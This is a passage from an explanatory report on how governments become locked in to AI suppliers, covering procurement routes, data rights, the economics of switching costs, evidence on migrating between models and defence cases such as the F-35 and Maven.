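# Government dependence on AI suppliers: lock-in and the ability to audit, replace or switch off

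## What does it mean for a government to be locked in to an AI supplier?

Governments get much of their artificial intelligence from private companies, or suppliers, and they often rent it rather than buy it. A buyer is locked in when it would prefer another supplier but stays because leaving would cost too much or take too long. Its switching cost is everything it would have to spend or lose to leave (money, time, retraining, new approvals, disrupted work). Lock-in is narrower than dependence. A tax office that relies on one company's software every day depends on that company, even if it is content with the software. It is locked in only if it would rather switch but the switching cost is too high, and it may not find this out until it has a reason to leave.

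Governments buy a lot of AI, though every count of it has gaps. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), but that total leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Most of the money is in defence. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts and could spend up to a ceiling of $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it at the Defense Department. A keyword search also misses AI bought as part of a contract for something else. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) used a similar method and put Britain's public-sector AI contracts at £1.18 billion in 2025 and at more than £1.5 billion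 by October 2026.

### The layers of a government AI system

An official who types a question into an AI tool sees one screen. Several companies may stand behind it.

The bottom layer is the cloud, which consists of computers, storage and security services rented from a company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic builds the model, the trained program that runs on those computers and produces text, image labels or predictions. A data platform gathers the agency's records, controls who can see each one, and feeds them to the model. An integrator is a company that builds other companies' products into the platform a government uses, and it often owns the data platform too. The top layer is the agency's workflow, which consists of the forms, rules and habits that staff use to turn an output into a decision.

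A real arrangement of this kind dates from November 2024, when Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's AI Platform, on Amazon's cloud. Palantir hosted the models in an environment with a Pentagon security accreditation, Impact Level 6, that only a limited number of companies hold. So one company made the model, another ran the platform, a third supplied the machines, and the agencies' analysts did their work on top. An agency that reaches a model this way may have no contract with the model's developer at all. Even a simpler purchase can involve a middleman. GSA's *Buy SI*, the buying page of the General Services Administration, which purchases for the whole US government, sends agencies that want ChatGPT or Gemini to a reseller. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the present administration's term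 for AI.)

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain that runs from the developer, to the deployer who adapts the model to a purpose, to the user. It finds that no single actor controls the whole chain or fully understands how it works. The user knows best what the system is for and what would happen if it failed, but may not know about limitations that the developer found long before.

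A government can become locked in at any of these layers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how applications built around one model's peculiarities become costly to move to another, and how developers make switching harder by bundling their own tools with the model. It also notes that the large cloud companies often supply the services in between, so layers that look separate may belong to one firm.

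An agency can become less locked in at one layer and remain locked in at another. USAi, a platform that GSA runs for federal agencies, offers a single programming interface to models from several companies, which should make it easier to swap one model for another. But it does not by itself move an agency's records off another company's data platform or retrain staff whose daily work depends on a particular tool.

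### How governments buy AI

How officials choose a supplier and whose terms govern the deal afterwards both affect lock-in. The two vary separately, but discussions of government buying tend to treat them as one.

Governments normally choose suppliers through open competition. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal contracts. Its current competition rules, published as *FAR Overhaul*, require officials to seek "full and open competition" unless a listed exception applies. British authorities can run a single-stage open procedure or design their own multi-stage process, which the government's guidance, *Module 3 procurement procedures*, calls the competitive flexible procedure.

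A framework contract allows much of the procurement work to be done in advance. The UK's *Procurement Act 2023* defines a framework as a contract that provides for later contracts to be awarded to one or more of its suppliers. Companies win a place on the framework, and public bodies then order from them, normally after a further competition among those companies. The Act allows an award without further competition if the framework has only one supplier, or if it already sets the core terms and an objective way of choosing between suppliers. GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved suppliers with established prices, serves a similar purpose in the United States. AI buyers seem to favour frameworks. By Piggott's count, British public bodies have awarded just over a third of their AI contracts since 2018 through them, compared with roughly a quarter of public contracts in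 general.

A sole-source award is a contract that an agency gives to one supplier without competition, usually on the grounds that nobody else can do the work. In most cases, US officials must justify it in writing. Denford and colleagues found that competition was by far the most common approach in their sample of federal AI contracts, but that agencies awarded "a significant number" without competition.

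Contract terms depend heavily on how the government buys, as Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* The most common route treats AI as ordinary commercial software. The supplier's standard conditions, including its acceptable use policy, are then the starting point, and the supplier need not give the government wider rights than it gives other customers. An agency that orders through the GSA schedule inherits whatever terms GSA agreed and has little room to change them. A fully negotiated procurement gives officials the most freedom within the FAR to write their own terms on data, transparency and use, but it is slow, and agencies in a hurry tend to avoid it.

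Other transaction agreements lie outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the parties negotiate most of the terms. The Defense Department used them in 2025 for deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Depending on who has more bargaining power, this freedom can result in broad rights for the department or restrictions set by the supplier. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, repeated an earlier warning that these agreements risk less accountability and transparency than FAR contracts.

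These categories overlap. An agency may buy on commercial terms with or without real competition, and a framework order may carry terms that the agency had no part in drafting. In one case from the audit, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have missed their deadlines, so they used an existing one. They then found that its terms did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

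Government agencies acquire some AI without a separate decision to buy it. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts, reports the same pattern with free pilots, academic partnerships and new features in tools that agencies already had. Tillipman pointed out that when AI is added to an existing licence, an agency that wants special terms for it has to reopen the whole agreement, so the supplier's defaults typically stand. An agency can therefore come to rely on AI without having set any terms for it.

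### A service or a product

A government that buys AI as a product gets licensed software that it may be able to install and run itself. If it buys AI as a service, the supplier provides the capability and its outputs on a continuing basis, typically from machines the agency does not control. Most of the 44 contracts and agreements that GAO examined were for services. The auditors saw good reasons for this: models can become less reliable over time and need continual checking, and officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems thought the quality of the supplier's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm.

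When a service contract ends, the agency loses access and keeps only what it has exported and has the right to use. An agency that bought a product may still have a working copy, though an ageing one. Much depends on the licence, however, since a product can also carry a recurring fee. The Army rejected proposals to license AI for its XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

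### Three abilities, and the difference between a right and an ability

A government's control over a system it depends on rests on whether it can inspect the system, replace it and shut it down. Each of these involves a legal right, which comes from a statute or a contract, and a practical ability, which comes from people, access, money, time and a working alternative. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) points out that a state can retain legal jurisdiction over a cloud service and still have no practicable way to change provider without disrupting delivery. Such a state has lost what Tran calls "retained option value", the alternatives that remain feasible after a government has committed itself to a technology.

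To inspect a system, an agency needs an audit right, a contractual or legal right to examine the system, its records or its supplier. It also needs staff who know what to look for and a supplier that has kept usable records. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting access to data scientists, software engineers and other specialists. Practice also seems to lag behind formal duties to examine AI. Agencies must report on testing, monitoring and other safeguards for "high-impact" uses, broadly those where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. This is evidence of incomplete reporting, but some of those agencies may have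 done the tests without writing them up, so the figure is a weak guide to how many could inspect their systems.

To replace an AI system, a government needs the right to end the contract or let it lapse. It also needs data rights, which are legal rights to use, copy, change and share the system's data, software and technical documents. In practice, it must also be able to move data, configurations or models to another system in a form that works there (portability). Another supplier must also offer a suitable system. On a US government network, the new system cannot run without its own formal security approval, called an authority to operate.

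A government can also have the ability to do something with an AI system's output but lack the right to do it. FEMA used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial images, and other federal and state bodies could have used the results in disaster recovery. FEMA officials told GAO that they could not share the results because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

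Shutting a system down is legally the simplest of the three, at least in the United States, where the government can normally terminate a commercial contract for its own convenience even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. It is also easy in practice when little depends on the system. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts before it went into production, having decided that the tool added too little to justify its cost. Many agencies may still be at that stage, since Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet reached deployment. Contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed uses whose origin the agencies disclosed, so outside suppliers are most common where a shutdown would be most disruptive.

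Suppose a state unemployment office pays for an AI service that reads claims and recommends decisions on 10,000 of them a week. The contract lets the office terminate on thirty days' notice. Auditors discover that the system wrongly turns down people with irregular working hours, and the director wants to stop using it. But the office let most of its claims examiners go after the system came in, and the twenty who remain can decide only 1,000 claims a week between them. A new supplier would need forty weeks to get through a competition, obtain security approval and connect its system to the office's old records. Without the current system, the backlog would grow by 9,000 claims a week and reach 360,000 before the replacement started, so the director keeps the system and asks the supplier for a fix. She still has the right to terminate the contract, but she lacks a fallback, which is the people,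 procedures or second system that carry on the work when the main system stops.

The supplier may also be able to restrict or switch off the system. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the risk that a company's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will narrow what a military organisation can do in practice, whatever its formal authority. The paper makes an argument about system design and offers no measurements, but OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon gives that argument some support. The published part of the contract lets the department use the company's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also said that it would run the models only in the cloud and keep "full discretion" over its safety systems, including automatic filters that monitor use. Tillipman observed that if a filter blocked something lawful, the outcome would depend on whether the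 government had a contractual right to demand the filter's removal, and that the contract language that would settle this was not public.

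## How do switching costs build up, and how large can they get?

Switching costs usually come from sensible investments. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces them to any investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to repeat for a new one, such as staff training, data connections or a security review.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

Suppliers compete hardest for the first contract, because a buyer who has already invested in using their product is worth more to them than a new one. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) show this with a simple model in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Two identical suppliers want to serve one buyer over two periods. Serving the buyer costs a supplier c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching suppliers between periods would cost the buyer s, and neither supplier can commit in advance to a second-period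 price.

Suppose supplier A wins the first contract. In the second period, its rival can charge no less than its own cost, c₂, and switching would cost the buyer a further s. Supplier A can therefore charge just under c₂ + s and keep the buyer. Both suppliers foresee this profit when they bid for the first contract, so they compete the first price down to c₁ − s, which is s below the cost of supplying that contract. The buyer gets a discount of s and later pays a premium of s, so its total bill is c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching had cost nothing.

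Lock-in does not harm the buyer in this model, but Farrell and Klemperer consider the model a misleading guide to real markets because competition for the first contract often fails to return all of the later profit to the buyer. They think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. In government, there is the further problem that the early discount benefits whoever signed the first contract, while the officials who pay the premium years later may work under a different budget or administration. According to Klemperer, the pattern of early discounts and later premiums is clearest when sellers can tell new buyers from committed ones, for instance because they negotiate each price individually. Many large government contracts are negotiated this way.

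Klemperer wrote in 2005 that there was little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise suppliers' profits, though the few laboratory experiments suggested that they do. Farrell and Klemperer cite Greenstein's 1993 study of US government agencies' mainframe computer purchases in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy again from their existing supplier, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons why that supplier might have suited them.

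Lock-in may also weaken oversight. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a formal model in which a buyer monitors an AI supplier's conduct. Monitoring achieves less as switching costs rise, because a supplier has little reason to fix a fault for a buyer who cannot credibly threaten to leave. This result is theoretical, not measured, but it suggests that lock-in harms a government partly in ways that its spending doesn't show.

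### When does leaving pay?

Leaving pays when the gains from the new supplier, added up over the years the agency expects to enjoy them, exceed the switching cost. Let g be the yearly gain (a lower price, plus the money value of any better service), S the switching cost, T the number of years and r the discount rate, which reflects the fact that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. The agency should leave if

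g × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r > S

The fraction is the annuity factor, the present value of one dollar a year for T years.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency rents an AI service, and a rival offers an equally good one for $20 million a year. Switching would cost the agency $30 million. To recover that over five years at a 5% discount rate, the agency would have to save about $6.9 million a year ($30 million divided by an annuity factor of 4.33). The incumbent can therefore charge up to about $26.9 million a year, roughly 35% more than its rival, before switching would save the agency money.

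The result depends on how long the agency can count on the savings. If it can count on only three years, the annuity factor falls to 2.72 and the incumbent's margin rises to $11 million a year, or 55%. AI probably shortens the horizon, since all the suppliers release new models every few months and a rival's advantage may not last five years. A rival can reduce the incumbent's margin by offering to pay part of the cost of moving. With a five-year horizon, a $10 million payment would reduce it to $4.6 million a year.

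These margins are upper limits. The incumbent does not know S exactly and may charge less for fear of losing other contracts. It can also use its position to offer slower support or worse terms at the same price, which an agency might find harder to notice than a price increase.

The US Department of Agriculture seems to have faced this kind of choice over office software. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, to avoid even higher switching costs. The paper credits the figure to a 2021 GAO publication and does not explain how the department estimated the cost of leaving, although the decision depended on that estimate.

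### What an agency would have to do again

A prompt is the written instruction that tells a model what to do. Developers adjust the wording by trial and error until the model gives the results they want, and some of those adjustments suit only that model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem at Tursio, a company whose search tool turns plain-English questions into database queries and calls a model an average of 33 times per question. Tursio's prompts passed every test on the OpenAI model its engineers had written them for, but only 98% and 97.3% of the tests on two later OpenAI models. Those failures were enough to break the company's automated release process. New prompts restored a perfect score on one of the later models. The company also built a set of 110 test questions from its customers' real workloads so that it could adapt more quickly to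 future models.

Tursio stayed with one supplier. Results are mixed when prompts are moved between different companies' models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that a prompt optimised for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4% on average on a language-reasoning test. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 transfers on chess puzzles, of which 31 helped the new model, 16 hurt it and two made no difference. One model's prompt improved all seven of the others, while another's made five of them worse. An agency could not tell in advance whether a transfer would help or hurt, and the more prompts it has accumulated, the more testing it would need to find out.

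**Agents.** An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools. It runs inside a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, controls what information it keeps in view and reports errors to it. Harnesses seem to fit some models better than others. *EvoX* (2026) compared harnesses across six models. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, completing 74.8% of tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best in OpenAI's Codex, completing 80.2%. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that changing the harness can sharply lower a model's score or make the model several times more expensive to run.

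Other experiments suggest that harnesses create less lock-in. *HarnessNet* (2026) built up a harness around one small open model, then swapped in two others. Both improved greatly on household tasks that they had mostly failed without the harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate harnesses generally matter less as models improve, so this source of lock-in may shrink. On a standard set of programming problems, one elaborate harness beat a minimal one by 9.6 percentage points with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 4.1 points with that model's successor.

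**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning trains a model further on the buyer's own examples. The resulting changes can't be transferred to a different model. An agency that still has its examples and the right to use them can fine-tune the replacement, but it has to pay for the training and then check the results. The cost grows with the number of fine-tuned models the agency runs.

**Test suites.** Overall scores are a poor guide to whether a new model is safe to adopt. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put each of 900 questions to successive OpenAI models 50 times, to separate real changes from chance. Upgrades that raised the overall score by up to 7.3 percentage points still made the model reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. A benefits office would need tests based on its own cases to find out whether an upgrade had made the model worse at handling, say, claims from people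 with irregular hours. Such a suite is expensive to build, but it is the one item on this list that makes later moves cheaper, provided that the agency owns it and has not tailored it to one model.

**Tool connections and stored context.** Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists what ties an organisation to its AI supplier, including past conversations, connections to other applications, and the credentials and access policies for each connection. These accumulate with use. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to tools and data, helps with part of the problem. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that sign-in, model selection and the user interface often remain specific to one supplier, and that memory and document indexes stored on the supplier's machines are costly to export.

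Some switching costs are small and brief. Suppliers charge less to reread a long text that their machines have recently processed, but a new supplier must process it from scratch. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in computing cost on a small open model. Processing a very long text from scratch cost 237 times as much as rereading it, but still less than a tenth of a cent. The extra cost ends once the new supplier has processed the text.

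**Security approval.** Obtaining a new authority to operate can be slow, even for a good replacement. When the Pentagon decided in early 2026 to remove Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which quotes her, adds that staff must remove each integration piece by piece. The effort needed for approval depends more on how many networks and programs a system connects to than on how heavily people use it.

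**Staff knowledge.** Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and people who use one for months learn which answers to check twice. Kahn worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, early in a switch, when staff will still be looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The heaviest users, who have built the most customised ways of working, are the most exposed. This cost grows with use, although a new version from the same supplier can also make some of the knowledge obsolete.

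Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a buyer incurs once for each system, from transactional costs, which it incurs at every switch. Staff who already know two systems can switch between them without retraining. An agency that regularly uses a second model has therefore already incurred much of the learning cost of moving to it, and can avoid much of the transactional cost by keeping that model's approval current.

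### How much work does a change of model take?

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of the work needed to switch models. AI suppliers withdraw old models on their own schedule, sometimes with only 60 days' notice, and every application that still calls a withdrawn model fails. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced a withdrawn OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. The amount of work varied greatly with the kind of application.

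| Kind of application | Changes examined | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from a document store | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the three heavier kinds needed between 224 and 411 lines, so the gap between fine-tuning and the other two may be narrower than it appears in the table. All three still clearly needed more than simple prompting. Lines of code are also a crude measure of effort because they leave out testing, retraining and approval, and public GitHub projects are mostly much simpler than a government system.

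Some software includes an abstraction layer, which is code between an application and its models that lets programmers change the model in one place. Only 3% of the changes were made in code that already had one. Kim concludes that a layer reduces the work. But the median number of added lines was 20 with a layer and eight without, perhaps because projects that use a layer are more complicated to begin with.

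When a supplier withdraws a model, an agency using it must rewrite and retest whether it stays with that supplier or leaves, so only the extra cost of leaving should count towards S. A withdrawal should therefore be a good time to leave. But in cases where programmers named the new model, only 8% had changed supplier, and another 16% had added a second supplier alongside the first. Many may have been content with their supplier, so this is weak evidence of lock-in.

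*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells software to customer-service centres, moved a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month off Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Verint first vetted possible replacements for bias, privacy, licensing and regional availability, which ruled out many before anyone tested their answers. Two OpenAI models then failed because they could not reliably produce the output format the product required. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far the company could trust its automatic scoring. Verint chose one model from Alibaba and one from Amazon, and the resulting system was cheaper, faster and at least as accurate. The old prompt needed little work and, according to the paper, "generalizes surprisingly well across models".

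### Are AI models interchangeable?

Verint's experience supports the view that lock-in to a model is becoming less of a problem. Dubach takes this view in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, saying that switching models means "changing two lines of code" because nearly every supplier accepts requests in the format that OpenAI established. He adds that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell in three years from $30 to $0.10 per million tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers charge).

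Open-weight models strengthen the case. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines, so no supplier can withdraw them. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many suppliers' models, and found that open models averaged 89.6% of the performance of closed ones and cost $0.23 per million tokens, against $1.86 for closed models. Open models usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

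Most OpenRouter customers paid for closed models in 2025, which Taboga attributes partly to switching costs. That seems doubtful, since changing models on OpenRouter takes very little effort. Customers may have paid for better results on hard tasks, or for a company they trusted. Later figures suggest that they were not stuck. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% that July, although their absolute use kept growing. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, and few need anything like a government authority to operate.

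AI can also do some of the migration work. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* tested automatic prompt translation on 128,000 labelled examples. The translated prompts matched those written by human experts and took 97% fewer manual rounds of revision, though output formats and supplier-specific formatting still had to be handled separately. *PromptBridge* (Wang, 2025) reports that a method for converting one model's prompts into prompts for another improved accuracy and reduced effort. AI coding tools may also let an organisation replace a whole application. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm that uses AI to write its own software swaps dependence on an application supplier for a looser dependence on model and cloud suppliers.

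The counterargument is that lock-in moves to other parts of the service. Taboga points out that customers buy a service that combines the model with a harness, tools, search systems and the machines that run them. Public administrations also need documented data handling, auditability and a company they can hold liable, none of which downloaded model parameters alone provide. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) says that software for routing requests between models may lower switching costs over time, but predicts that dependence will persist where a product relies on one model's features or on fine-tuning. Ordinary software may also become harder to leave because, as *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* notes, suppliers are adding AI assistants that learn how each customer works.

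Falling prices are a weaker argument than they first appear, because they reduce the bill but not the cost of retraining staff or repeating a security review. They also leave less money to save by switching. In the invented example, suppose the rival now charges $10 million a year instead of $20 million. The agency still needs to save $6.9 million a year to justify a $30 million move, so the incumbent can now charge 69% more than its rival.

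Automatic rewriting reduces only the cost of converting code and prompts. If that were $6 million of the $30 million and AI removed 90% of it, S would fall to $24.6 million and the incumbent's margin would fall from $6.9 million to about $5.7 million a year. The agency would be better off, but switching would still be expensive. This split is hypothetical, and the true proportion for a government system is uncertain because the published measurements come from companies and open-source projects. The limited evidence suggests that replacing the model itself is often a modest job, and that approvals, integrations and retraining take longer.

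Interchangeable models may benefit the integrator rather than the government. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" on the platform through which the Pentagon used Claude. That strengthens the integrator's position in negotiations with model developers, but it doesn't help an agency leave the integrator. Taboga draws a similar lesson from the spread of free software in the 1990s: a firm that controls a bottleneck gains when the products used alongside it become cheap, because it can keep charging for access. Whether an agency gets any of the savings from cheaper models then depends on how easily it could leave the platform.

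## Who controls the data, formats and software, and what has defence learned about it?

The cost of leaving a supplier depends partly on what a government is allowed to take with it, and armed forces were arguing with their suppliers about this long before they bought AI. When a US agency pays a company to develop something, the company normally keeps ownership and gives the government a licence. The terms of that licence are called data rights, and in defence contracts they depend mainly on who paid for the development.

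| Class | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Public money paid for all of the development | Use, change and share the material for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | Public and private money both paid | Use it freely inside government and give it to other companies for government work; the rights normally become unlimited after five years |
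| Limited rights (technical data) | Private money paid for all of it | Use it inside government, but generally not pass it to another company or manufacture from it |
| Restricted rights (non-commercial software) | Private money paid for all of it | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it |
| Commercial licence | The supplier already sells the software to the public | Whatever the supplier's standard licence allows, unless it conflicts with federal law |

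Civilian agencies have similar classes, apart from government purpose rights, which are a defence category. The two sides can also negotiate a special licence.

The US government has unlimited rights to data needed to install, operate and maintain a system and to train people on it, regardless of who paid, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025). But the statute excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", which officials told GAO is often needed for maintenance. Programme offices and suppliers therefore disagree about what the law covers, and GAO has asked Congress to clarify it.

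Rights in a product depend on who paid to develop each part, down to the smallest part that the parties can separate. Suppose a company builds a data platform with its own money, and an agency then pays it to write a module that ranks flood warnings. The agency may get unlimited rights in the module. But if the module relies on the platform's functions at every step, no other supplier can run it, and the agency can use it only as long as it keeps renting the platform.

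A right to data is also of little use without a copy of the data. The government gets a copy only if the contract lists the data as a deliverable and somebody checks the delivery. Staff on the F/A-18 fighter programme check 5% of each delivery and return all of it if they find an error. They told GAO they had rejected 80% of deliveries because the supplier had marked the data with improper restrictions. Programmes also lose track of what they have bought. An Air Force search tool showed that the F-15 programme already had full rights to a part that was causing it trouble. By February 2025, programmes could no longer use the tool, which had run short of funding.

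These problems seem to be common. The Defense Department questioned more than 200 programmes, and half of those that answered said that gaps in data or rights had hindered competition and the government's own repair work. They also said that most of their justifications for sole-source contracts stemmed from inadequate data, software or licence rights. Nearly half considered the supplier's price for the missing rights unfair. Buying every right at the outset may have drawbacks too. Officials told GAO that asking for more than a programme needs raises its costs and can deter companies from bidding.

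### Data that only one system can read

A buyer can own its data and still be unable to use them elsewhere. Suppose a benefits agency's contract says it owns all its case records. When the agency ends the contract, the supplier hands over ten million rows. One column contains the number 47, but the table showing that 47 means "payment suspended pending medical review" is part of the supplier's software. The links between claims and appeals exist only as the platform's internal identifiers. The rules on who may open which record are in a separate module that isn't exported. The agency has received everything the contract promised, but a new supplier would need months to work out what the data mean.

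Undocumented interfaces cause similar problems for systems still in use. An interface is the set of requests one program uses to get data from another. If only the current supplier knows how its interface behaves, a rival that replaces one part of the system risks breaking the others.

In the F-35 fighter programme, the supplier officially delivers data as static copies. One official told GAO that these are often out of date by the time staff review them. To see current data, the programme pays for access to the supplier's own systems.

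Incompatible formats are also one reason governments buy data platforms. The Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that Palantir supplies to the US military, combines data from many sources on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US command for the Middle East connected 179 sources to it in 2024. Drew Cukor, who founded the Pentagon's Maven programme, said that analysts had previously spent 97% of their time assembling data. The platform is valuable because somebody has translated the data from each source. But if those translations exist only inside one company's product, a replacement supplier has to redo them.

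### The F-35

Lockheed Martin's F-35 is the Defense Department's most expensive weapon system. When the programme began in the late 1990s, the department decided not to buy the aircraft's technical data, according to GAO's *F-35 Aircraft*. Officials said they had wanted to reduce costs and make the suppliers responsible for keeping the aircraft flying.

The missing data range from source code to part numbers. The programme never acquired the source code it would need to maintain the aircraft's software, which runs to more than 8 million lines. The military services maintain software on other aircraft and could probably do so here, but only the suppliers can work on this code. Repair manuals are rarely detailed enough for staff at military repair depots to fix components. Maintainers also lack the explanations of how each system works that come with older fighters such as the F-16. They often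 cannot look up part numbers, because Lockheed Martin owns the database that holds them.

GAO surveyed all 15 US installations that operated the aircraft. Fourteen answered the question about part numbers, and all of them relied to some extent on suppliers' staff to provide them. Seven needed this help about half the time or more, and another three always needed it. Maintainers who needed technical guidance could wait up to 60 days for an answer. During one deployment, a unit had to bring a manufacturer's representative to its ship by helicopter to deal with an ejection seat.

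In early 2023, repairing a component took 141 days on average, against a goal of 60 to 90. Military depots were more than twice as fast as the original manufacturers, but the programme still sent 73% of components to the manufacturers because the depots could not yet do the work. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, though officials considered about 70% of that backlog normal. To keep aircraft flying, the programme bought new parts instead of repairing old ones, although buying generally costs more. The estimated lifetime cost of "sustaining support", the category that includes much of the suppliers' labour, rose by $68 billion, or 61%, between 2018 and 2020, which officials blamed on the continued reliance on that labour.

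Missing data only partly explained the depots' delays. Programme officials said the main cause had historically been a lack of money, since the services preferred to spend on new aircraft. Disputes over data then pushed some of the depots' repair work back to around 2028. In one dispute, a subcontractor was reluctant to share its data with the government for fear that Lockheed Martin would get hold of them. A similar dispute could arise when a government buys an AI model through an integrator that might also compete with the model's developer.

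The aircraft's readiness has worsened since then. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 44% of the time in fiscal year 2025, down from 67% in 2021. They could perform all of their missions only 25% of the time, down from 38%. The department expects to spend $1.6 trillion to operate and support its F-35s over the programme's life. A recovery plan calls for $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. It covers every major problem GAO had previously identified except access to technical data.

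It is hard to say how much of the decline the department could have avoided by buying the data. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline to scarce parts, corrosion and new aircraft that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late. Some of these problems stem from data and code that the government does not control. For example, maintainers cannot repair serious corrosion without the supplier's help because they lack the technical data. Other causes, such as the department underestimating how many spare parts it would need, have little to do with data rights.

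The dependence also seems to affect how well the government can enforce performance. Between 2020 and 2023, the programme paid Lockheed Martin more than $114 million in incentive fees meant to improve readiness and supply, but both mostly stagnated or worsened. The contracts set readiness targets well below what the services required, and officials told GAO that the company "has a lot of leverage in negotiations". This fits the theoretical prediction that oversight achieves less when a supplier knows the buyer cannot leave, although officials also said that the services' requirements were higher than suppliers thought possible.

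Regaining control has been slow. GAO recommended in 2014 that the department work out which F-35 data and rights it had and which it needed. The programme released an intellectual property strategy in July 2025, but GAO still does not consider its recommendation fully implemented. All seven recommendations in GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) were still open in March 2026. The services must take over management of the aircraft's support by October 2027, but the department plans to finish transferring several parts of that work, including technical data, by the end of 2028.

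Seven partner nations and several other foreign customers share F-35 spare parts, repair depots and training with the United States. Nearly 100 rules govern how the participants divide costs, and departing from a rule requires the consent of every participant affected. The partners' aircraft run on the same suppliers' code. They also need mission data files, which help an aircraft's sensors recognise radars and other threats. Britain, Australia and Canada prepare theirs at a joint laboratory on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. An F-35 with old mission data can still fly, but it is worse at recognising new threats. A partner can therefore own its aircraft and still rely on American institutions and companies to keep them useful. The late software that grounded new American jets suggests that even the United States, the largest customer, cannot always get its updates on time.

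### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the battlefield. Google was an early supplier but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. "Maven" refers to the whole programme, which includes computer-vision models that pick out objects in satellite and drone images. The Maven Smart System is the software platform on which users see those detections, compare ways to strike a target and order the strike. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes the system as "powered by the Palantir Platform".

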